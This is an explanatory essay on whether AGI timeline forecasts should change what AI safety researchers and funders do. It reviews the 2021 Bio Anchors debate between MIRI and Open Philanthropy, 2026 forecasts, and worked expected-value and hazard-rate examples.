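# Whether AGI timeline estimates should change what safety researchers and funders do

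## What is an AGI timeline, and when does a decision depend on one?

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can do, although people set the threshold differently. Some forecasters prefer to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, because the term doesn't specify what kind of system causes the change.

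People who work on AI safety care about when AGI will arrive because they expect it to bring serious dangers. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. Many of them most want to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The research needed to prevent it takes time, as does training researchers, so it seems natural for researchers choosing projects and foundations choosing grants to want to know how many years are left.

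Safety researchers and funders have long disagreed about how much they need to know about when AGI will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that building superhuman AI with present methods would be disastrous. In 2021, its researchers doubted that anyone could know the date or much needed to. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, commissioned long reports to estimate the date, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, and used them to help decide grants.

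### One forecast, several dates

A careful forecaster's AGI timeline is a probability distribution that spreads the chance of arrival over many years, though people usually quote a single year. There are several ways to summarize the distribution. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

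These would all give a similar picture of a narrow, symmetrical forecast, but AGI forecasts are wide and lopsided. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting AGI soon. Earlier in 2026, his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A journalist could have accurately reported his forecast as "2028", "2030" or "probably within 25 years".

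The distribution has a long right tail partly because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades later. Another reason is that AI progress depends on computing power and the number of researchers, and the AI Futures Project expects both to grow more slowly the further out it projects. If AGI has not arrived by the time that growth slows, each later year adds less progress, so the remaining probability is spread over more years. Evidence against short timelines can therefore leave a forecaster less certain than before, because it moves probability into the flat part of the curve.

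### The date of what?

Forecasters also attach their dates to different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later post from the same group, concentrates on the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which, roughly, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. When the AI Futures Project plots AGI dates, it uses a third and harder milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

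Other definitions do not match the levels of this ladder. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outdo the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The public forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and for the first general AI system, and in late October 2026 the community forecasts for the two were more than three years apart. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the second, harder question requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic skill and do well on set tests of knowledge and programming. A system could fail on the robotics alone and still do most office work, or meet every criterion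 and still be unable to replace a human worker.

Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee complains that nobody will know how to score it.

Ajeya Cotra argues in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that these differences hide much of the real disagreement. She says people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. She then imagines that some time in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the "fast takeoff" view, AI would improve itself for some months, then take weeks or months to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On a "slow" view, AI must also automate its own physical production first, but an unrecognisable world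 is still only years away. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect neither, and think research would speed up modestly or continue at its present pace. People with any of these views could give 2028 as their AGI date and still disagree by decades about when the world will change, and therefore about how long safety work has to succeed.

The date that matters for a decision may not be any of those above. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between when a capability arrives, when it has physical impact, when humans drop out of AI research, when a takeover is visible, and when we pass a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A law or a company's choice of training method might settle a great deal before AGI exists. If takeoff is slow, the most important decisions could come years after AGI. Someone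 who plans to influence those decisions needs to estimate when they will be made, and a median AGI date is only a rough substitute for that estimate.

### Forecasts as of November 2026

Estimates moved quickly during 2026, so each figure needs its date as well as its definition.

| Source | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029; Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
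| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
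| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |

The AI Futures forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided to forecast what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that they had been unclear on the point. Anyone who expects governments or companies to impose a pause should therefore expect later dates than theirs. The median in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so an unconditional median would be later than 2050.

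The largest shift came in November. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

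That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. The report includes several other extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these draw on Anthropic's own accounts of how much its staff gain from AI. Its authors also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Outsiders cannot check METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that matters most for extrapolation, because Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts the direction of the revision but still thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely.

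Other forecasters had also been shortening their timelines before the METR report. In June, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was June 2028, about nine months later than the October figure. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two or three years away in October 2026, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to read his dates as pure forecasts.

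The panel's 2050 estimate is later partly because its definition is demanding and partly because the panel answered in April and May. Its track record is another reason to discount the estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. This is decent evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about whether the last steps to AGI will be hard, which is the main disagreement between forecasts of 2028 and 2050. For now, there are serious sources for a median of a year or two and for a median of more than 20 years.

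### When a forecast changes a choice

Many decisions do not depend on AGI timelines, so such a wide spread is less alarming than it would otherwise be. A forecast matters to a decision when a plausible change in the forecast would change which option is best. A small example shows how demanding that condition is.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. Option A is a crash programme of tests on existing AI systems, worth 10 (in whatever units the foundation uses for good done) if AGI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Option B is a doctoral programme, worth 6 if AGI comes early and 9 if late. Write *p* for the chance of early arrival. Then the expected values are

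A: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

B: 6*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 3*p*

and they are equal when *p* = 5/9, or about 56%. Below that the foundation should choose B, and above it A.

If a new forecast doubled the chance of early arrival from 20% to 40%, it would be major news in the field, but the foundation should still choose B. The value of A would rise from 5.2 to 6.4, and the value of B would fall from 8.4 to 7.8. A move from 50% to 60% is half as large, but it would change the better choice from B to A. If there were also an option C, worth 11 if AGI arrives early and 10 if it arrives late, no forecast would change the decision, because C is the best option in both cases.

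The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of better forecasting. At *p* = 50% the foundation picks B and expects 7.5. If it could learn for certain which case it was in, it would choose A half the time and get 10, and B the other half and get 9, for an average of 9.5. Certainty is therefore worth 2, and the foundation should spend no more than that on research into the date. At *p* = 20% certainty is worth only 0.8, because the foundation would usually still choose B.

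Real research gives much less than certainty. Suppose a study will move the estimate from 50% to either 40% or 60%, with equal chances. The foundation would expect 7.8 from B at 40% and 7.6 from A at 60%, an average gain of 0.2 over deciding without the study. A study that could only move the estimate to 45% or 55% would not help with this decision, however good its methods, because B is the best choice at both estimates.

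The payoff estimates are as open to doubt as the probability. If the testing programme were worth 7 in the late case instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 56% to 33%, and raising *p* from 20% to 40% would change the choice. A funder unsure of its payoffs may therefore learn more by studying the projects than the date. The choice also flips sharply at the threshold partly because the funder has to pick a single project. A foundation that can divide its money between projects with diminishing returns would shift the split gradually as *p* changes.

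### Turning a median into a yearly chance

Many practical choices turn on whether AGI arrives before a project pays off, and for those it helps to have a chance per year. The simplest way to get one is to assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived before, is always the same. With a hazard rate *h*, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). At the median that chance is one half, so

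*h* = ln 2 / median ≈ 0.693 / median.

| Median | Hazard rate per year | Chance of no AGI after 5 years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 31% | 6 months to 10 years |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 71% | 1.5 to 33 years |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 89% | 4.6 to 100 years |

Because *h* is a continuous rate, it is slightly higher than the chance of arrival within the first 12 months. With a median of three years, that chance is 21%, compared with the 23% in the table. The difference is negligible for the longer medians.

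Real forecasts do not have a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, the most likely time for AGI to arrive is always right now, whereas Kokotajlo's distribution peaked a couple of years ahead. A constant hazard also makes the tail too thin. With a median of four years, it puts the 90% point about 13 years out, while Kokotajlo's distribution put it more than 24 years out. Halstead's figures for the automated coder imply a falling hazard. The probability rises from zero to 60% between August 2026 and January 2030, an average hazard of about 27% a year, and then from 60% to 80% over the next five years, an average of about 14%.

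A constant hazard also ignores what forecasters learn as time passes. After ten years without AGI, someone who started with a ten-year median would still have a ten-year median, while a real forecaster would ask what had gone wrong with the original estimate. The formula is accurate enough to compare a three-year timeline with a thirty-year one. But for a project that produces results in six years instead of five, the formula's error can easily exceed the difference it is meant to measure.

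## What did MIRI and Open Philanthropy say about timing in 2021?

The 2021 arguments about timing among people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy were mostly about Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She couldn't find the first number directly, so she based several guesses on biology. For the main ones, she started from the computation that a human brain performs and estimated how much it would take to train a neural network of that size, either on tasks that take seconds or on tasks that take much longer. For the most extreme guess, she added up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history and got about 10^41 operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23. Cotra then projected how fast spending on training would rise, computation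 would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her weighted average of the guesses gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Why Yudkowsky rejected the date

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as an imaginary conversation with forecasters from 1988 onwards. He expects someone to build AGI eventually, because people keep trying and making progress, and human brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thinks that, as a rule of thumb, people almost never time a new development correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. People foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903, and he says that two years beforehand some still thought each was 50 years off.

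His explanation is that the date depends on three quantities. One is the available computing power, *C*(*t*), which has risen steadily enough for forecasters to extend the graph. Another is researchers' knowledge of how to build a mind, *K*(*t*), which also rises but which nobody knows how to measure. The last is *R*(*K*), the computing power that AGI would require at a given level of knowledge. (The symbols are not his.) AGI becomes possible at the first time *t* when

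*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Computing power keeps rising, and the amount needed for AGI keeps falling as knowledge grows, so there should be enough at some point. This is why Yudkowsky is willing to predict AGI "eventually". But a forecaster who knows only how much computing power will be available, *C*(*t*), cannot say when it will be enough.

Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the human retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, very close to his forecast, but he could not reliably predict when AI would arrive because he had no way of knowing how much hardware it would need.

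Yudkowsky thinks biology provides almost no evidence about that requirement. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either would use it.

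Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who estimates the computation AGI needs from today's methods, and treats errors in both directions as equally likely, will tend to give too late a date. Knowledge accumulates, so by 2040 there will probably be methods that need less computation than today's best. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this implies an improvement of about 50 times over the 15 years to 2021, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power. He did not believe they could. This was a minor point in a long essay, but the rate of algorithmic improvement later proved to be the largest source of error in Cotra's forecast.

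The essay's more quotable objection is weaker. Yudkowsky cites Charles Platt's half-joking law that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, and points out that Cotra's median was about 30 years from 2020. This coincidence is a reason to check the model for adjustable assumptions, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Yudkowsky's own early record is no better than Moravec's. He admits in the essay that in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level.

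### Unknowable or unnecessary?

Yudkowsky's essay supports the claim that nobody can know when AGI will arrive, but not the claim that nobody needs to know. He tells his imaginary opponents that he would "love to know the timelines too", which suggests he thinks the information would be useful.

His other writing that year supports this. In September he described the time left before AGI as a common resource, which AI researchers use up when they publish their results to gain status and pay. He wanted AI companies to let researchers keep discoveries secret without harming their careers. On this view an extra year is very valuable, but a researcher can see that secrecy would add time without knowing how many years are left. Someone who cares intensely about timing may therefore have little use for a forecast.

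MIRI's researchers did make some forecasts. In 2021 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. He thought it plausible that AI had come further since 1970 than it still had to go. He recalled that 15 years earlier, people who thought AGI was distant could point to things AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go. AI had since overcome nearly all of those barriers, and the ones people could still name were vague. Soares concluded from stories about the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi that the world looks much like this when an invention is close, although it can look similar when the invention is somewhat further off. He would not have been very shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI, but he could also imagine waiting another 20 years for that news. Soares was confident about the next half-century but predicted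 little about the next decade, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay.

The clearest statement of the other claim, that people hardly need to know the date, came the following year. Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that better timelines would change few decisions. A commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, went further and wrote that almost none of the timelines research so far had helped or deserved priority. He then softened this by listing which differences he thought were worth knowing about:

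| Which of these is true? | How much he cared |
|---|---|
| A 1% chance of AGI by 2100, or at least 10% | Worth knowing |
| A 1% chance by 2050, or at least 10% | Worth knowing |
| A one-third chance by 2050, or two thirds | Much less |
| 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, or 30% by 2030 and 80% by 2050 | Less still |

His reason is that a 10% chance of AGI already justifies putting alignment at or near the top of one's priorities, because AGI would matter so much and aligning the first AGI systems looks so difficult. He also thinks it takes very little evidence to reach 10% by 2100. Anyone who gives a lower figure has to be more than 90% sure that neither deep learning nor anything that follows it will produce AGI this century.

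That is a good argument about whether to make alignment a priority, but it is much less useful to someone who already works on alignment and is choosing a project. Under the later forecast in the bottom row, a project that produces results in 2030 has an 85% chance of doing so before AGI arrives. Under the earlier forecast, the chance is 70%, so the project loses less than a fifth of its value. For a project that produces results in 2050, the chance falls from 50% to 20%, so it loses more than half its value. The commenter cared least about this difference between forecasts, but it would matter a lot to anyone funding the slower project. Someone else in the thread asked about a more extreme pair, with medians of 2050 and 2027, which is roughly how far apart serious forecasts were in 2026.

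### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). His main complaint is that Cotra assumed only that researchers probably *could* build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, whereas Yudkowsky attacks the assumption that they *would*. If brute-force training of a very large model would work, and somebody will be able to afford it by a certain year, then that year is an upper limit on the date of transformative AI. Another group may find a cheaper way sooner, but nobody will have to wait for one. The limit is soft because developers with enough computing power might still be unable to find the right data or set up tasks on which a model can practise.

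Karnofsky had recently made the same case to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). There he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI in the way Cotra's calculation pictures. He would sooner bet on narrow AI systems that gradually broaden as they attract money and produce data, and he thinks the model ignores factors that are almost certain to be significant. He still finds it useful for deciding which probabilities are defensible:

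| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third to 90% |

Karnofsky bases his estimate for 2060 on Cotra's projections, which suggest that developers could by then afford to train models ten times the size of the brain on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if that were not enough. On most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

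These ranges are very wide, and whether they are too wide depends on the decision. Karnofsky says the purpose he cares about most is deciding how seriously to take the possibility that this is the most important century in history. An estimate of "at least 10% by 2036" is very useful to a foundation deciding whether AI deserves a large share of its attention. But the foundation in the earlier example should switch from a doctoral programme to a crash programme of tests when the chance of early arrival reaches 56%. If "early" means before 2060, a range of 25–75% doesn't help it decide, because the threshold is inside the range.

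Karnofsky also disputes the argument from past failures. His own median was about 40 years away, and he knew people who had studied the same report and arrived at 15 years or less, so using the model does not reliably lead to an estimate of 30 years. He adds that forecasters who said "a few decades" over the past few decades seem to have given a good answer. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 forecast was much closer than the usual view that AI was too remote to think about. If Yudkowsky's shorter timelines are right, Moravec's forecast was better still. This answers Platt's law fairly well, but it does not answer the argument from the three quantities, because Moravec could have come close by luck.

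### How far apart were they?

The two organisations agreed that AGI was likely enough to worry about. Karnofsky's estimates imply a chance of a little over 50% by 2070, compared with Soares's 85%. Soares's figure was slightly above the range Karnofsky could sympathise with, whose upper end would be about 79% for 2070 if it rose steadily from 2060 to 2100. They were also forecasting slightly different events, AGI for Soares and transformative AI for Karnofsky. But either figure would be high enough for anyone who would make alignment a priority at a 10% chance.

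They also agreed, more than the tone of the exchange suggests, about which way Cotra's estimates were likely to be wrong. Cotra wrote that her long-run probabilities should in principle be too low, because she had estimated when one route to transformative AI would become available and somebody might well find another. For years as close as 2025, she expected her probabilities to be too high, because data, testing or regulation could delay developers who could already afford the computation.

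Karnofsky's distinction between bounds and dates leaves part of the dispute unresolved. After weighing the reasons to think her estimates too early or too late, Cotra recommended reading them as a "rough central estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky quotes this passage in his reply, but Yudkowsky was attacking the use of a central estimate. Karnofsky's version is easier to defend because it claims less than Cotra's headline did.

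Even a bound is useful only if brute-force training can work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it can. Yudkowsky suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design with existing training methods, it would stop improving much at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, it wouldn't matter when they could afford a far larger version. Karnofsky thought that something not far from GPT-3's design was a strong contender for transformative AI, although he called this view tentative too. Yudkowsky's essay spends relatively little time on this point, as Karnofsky complained.

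This disagreement comes from a difference in how people handle deep uncertainty. Yudkowsky recommends looking for a model that makes narrower predictions and, if the search fails, putting a probability distribution on one's own ignorance. He objects to centring that distribution on a number from an irrelevant calculation, and thinks that widening the intervals does not fix the mistake. Other researchers found MIRI's style of reasoning just as strange. In the discussion that followed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates between MIRI researchers and their critics, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he tried to represent the full range of possible futures and saw no reason to concentrate on a single main one. He was not talking about Bio Anchors, but someone who reasons this way will find a rough distribution more useful than Yudkowsky does.

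The disagreement that mattered most in practice was about the near future. Karnofsky had little sympathy for the view that transformative AI was more than 50% likely by 2036. Yudkowsky did not state a median, but Karnofsky read the essay as implying one between 2025 and 2040. The constant-hazard formula gives a rough idea of what these medians meant for a ten-year project starting in 2021. With Karnofsky's median of 2060, the project had an 84% chance of finishing before AGI. With a median of 2040 it had a 69% chance, and with a median of 2025 only 18%. A funder with a 2040 median could have funded many of the same ten-year projects as Karnofsky, but one with a 2025 median would have funded very few. Bio Anchors could not settle which of them was right, and Karnofsky conceded that it gave people who expected AGI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

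### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who had also written about Bio Anchors when it was new, considers an AGI date in the 2050s no longer plausible. That is slightly too strong, because the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a conditional median of 2050 in June. But the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus forecasters now expect AGI about 20 years earlier than Cotra did.

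Alexander thinks Cotra was right about how AI would progress. Developers have improved AI mainly by using more computation, and better algorithms have worked like a multiplier on the amount they have. Her mistake was about how fast the total would grow. For this he relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox of an updated version of the model, which Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Crox used data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, meaning the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of its use, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. The difference is large when it compounds. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is the scale Alexander has in mind, would take almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. (This is a cruder sum than either model does, and its results are not their dates.)

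Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's assumption amounts to an efficiency gain of about 1.3-fold a year, while the gain in Epoch's data was about 3-fold. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that no system could yet do. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not used up the easy gains. Her adjustment therefore moved the estimate in the wrong direction, though even the unadjusted figure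 of 1.7 would have been far too low.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander is encouraged that correcting a couple of parameters produces a date so close to current expectations. The match is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence for the method, because 2030 is still a forecast and the people who agree with it have been watching the same trends.

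Yudkowsky's predictions also have a mixed record. He expected researchers to reach AGI by some new route that no efficiency trend could capture, but Alexander sees no such break from the trend so far. The closest candidate was test-time compute, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers. It sped up progress from about 2024, but Alexander doubts the change was big enough to count. AI systems have also gone well beyond GPT-4, but developers added new training methods along the way, so this doesn't cleanly test what Yudkowsky said about GPT-3's exact design. He did better on the general direction, arguing that AGI would probably come before the 2050s because researchers would find something faster if deep learning was going to take that long. Alexander credits him with the conclusion, though deep learning itself now looks fast enough.

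The miss also fits Yudkowsky's argument about the three quantities. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, which people could measure, but was badly wrong about the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Her model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median, which was easier to avoid than the miss itself. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it was probably overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have given early dates a higher probability.

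Karnofsky's lower bound, "at least 10% by 2036", looks cautious now, and it was the bound a funder needed in order to take AGI seriously. His upper bound, "no more than 50% by 2036", conflicts with the current views of both Metaculus forecasters and the AI Futures Project. It may still have been reasonable on the evidence of 2021, but it could have persuaded a funder that slow projects had plenty of time, and Yudkowsky later charged that late forecasts had misdirected funding. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

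## Why might the difference between ten and thirty years matter little?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for ignoring most differences between timelines. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could know when AGI would arrive, but Wentworth thought that even people who knew would usually do the same work, unless AGI was very close.

### Eighteen months and five years

Wentworth argues that alignment researchers should do the same work whether AGI is ten years away or 100. He estimates that they would need about 18 months to implement whatever their best idea is at the time, run basic tests and deploy it. (His real guess is less than six months, but he allows extra because people underestimate how long projects take.) If AGI is further away than that, he thinks they don't need to start implementing yet and should look for a better idea, by improving their basic understanding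 and running whatever experiments add most to it.

A mentor may have to choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of technical study and an experienced researcher who can make progress now but is probably near the limit of their ability. Wentworth thinks timelines matter to this choice only if AGI might arrive within about five years. Otherwise he would invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring. He thinks the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years feels important because it may greatly affect humanity's chance of survival, even though it changes few decisions.

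Since nobody knows the date, the thresholds have to apply to probabilities. Wentworth said in the discussion of his argument that timelines matter when there is a non-trivial chance of takeoff within about 18 months. The constant-hazard formula shows roughly how that chance depends on the median:

| Median | Chance of AGI within 18 months | Chance of AGI within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29% | 69% |
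| 10 years | 10% | 29% |
| 30 years | 3% | 11% |
| 100 years | 1% | 3% |

For work that takes 18 months, moving the median from 30 years to 10 raises the chance of running out of time from 3% to 10%, which a researcher could reasonably ignore. For training that takes five years, the chance rises from 11% to 29%, which is harder to ignore. When someone asked Wentworth what he would think if an alignment idea took five years to put into use, he said he would probably care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still not much about the difference between 30 and 100.

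The argument is weaker where it assumes that all long-term research is alike. One commenter objected that many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines, so a researcher advised to "develop better ideas" still doesn't know which ones to develop. Suppose one programme takes two years and is worth 1 if it finishes before AGI, while another takes 15 years and is worth 2 if it does. With a median of ten years, the quick programme has an 87% chance of finishing in time and the slow one 35%, so their expected values are 0.87 and 0.71. With a median of 30 years, the chances are 95% and 71%, and the slow programme has the higher expected value, 1.41 to 0.95. Wentworth would count both as long-term research. His conclusion therefore holds only if few good projects take a decade or more, or if slow projects produce useful results along the way. Other commenters replied that the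 date is also evidence about what kind of AI will arrive, which affects which research is useful.

The argument also relied on the forecasts of its time. In 2022 Wentworth said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not happen within 18 months. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI within about 14 months, and the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was four years away. If these newer forecasts and Wentworth's reasoning are both right, timelines now matter for research and for training.

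His allowance for delays also starts to matter when AGI is expected this soon. A researcher who expects AGI at the end of 2027 can spend at least another eight months looking for better ideas if implementation takes less than six months, but is already late if it takes 18 months.

Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel can still follow Wentworth's 2022 advice. The panel's median forecast of 2050 implies about a 4% chance of AGI within 18 months and 14% within five years, assuming a constant hazard rate. When Wentworth wrote, nearly all forecasts fell on the same side of his thresholds, so it made little difference which one a researcher believed. Credible forecasts now fall on both sides, so researchers who accept his argument have more reason to care which is right.

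### Shared goals and particular choices

Miles Brundage reached a similar view through his work on AI policy. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he accepts that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away, but he thinks most of the necessary actions are the same across a more reasonable range. AI developers need to assess risks more rigorously, think harder about what they publish and talk to each other about safety. Governments need to start regulating AI seriously, and both need competent, well-intentioned staff. Someone also needs to do basic safety and policy research. Much of this would be worth doing just to manage existing AI systems, and the experience would help with later ones.

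Brundage also doubts that advance warning is as useful as it sounds. He cites David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. People who intervene early know too little about the technology, but it becomes harder to change if they wait. Collingridge recommended steps that policymakers could reverse or revise as they learned more. A good forecast seems to offer another way out, because it provides some of the information earlier.

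Brundage's experience at OpenAI made him sceptical that more confidence about timelines would help much. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at handling language and generating images, because they knew about projects at OpenAI and elsewhere. The forecast was right, but it didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study each system's capabilities and risks, some of which nobody could have anticipated, coordinate with other organisations, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. In about a decade of policy work, Brundage had seen few cases where more confidence about timelines would have helped much. He considers this perhaps his least compelling argument. It also draws on his experience as a policy researcher at an AI company, where he could respond to each system as it appeared. A foundation deciding whether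 to fund a ten-year project has to commit in advance.

One commenter agreed that broad goals hardly depend on timelines but said that particular choices often do. About once a week, when discussing careers or how to build the community of people concerned with AI risk, this commenter ended up saying that "it all depends on AI timelines". For example, people in policy tend to have most of their influence late in their careers, so technical research looks better by comparison if AGI is near. Recruiters who expect AGI early should concentrate on finding exceptional technical researchers. With moderate timelines they should put more into policy, and with long ones into broader ethical change, such as getting people to care about future generations. Another commenter pointed out that persuading talented people to work on alignment takes them away from other work, and how worthwhile that is depends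 on when AGI will arrive.

These replies are consistent with Brundage's list. His claim that "most actions" are insensitive to timelines is true of actions as broad as "get good people into government", but much less true of the choices a grantmaker routinely faces. A foundation may want competent people in government on any timeline, but it still has to decide whether to place experienced officials now or pay for undergraduates to study law.

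An action also isn't necessarily good just because it doesn't depend on timelines. The commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger, guessed that most efforts to place well-intentioned people at AI companies had done more harm than good, and thought regulation could plausibly be a bad idea too. Brundage replied that he should have separated the actions he personally believed in from those any reasonable observer would support.

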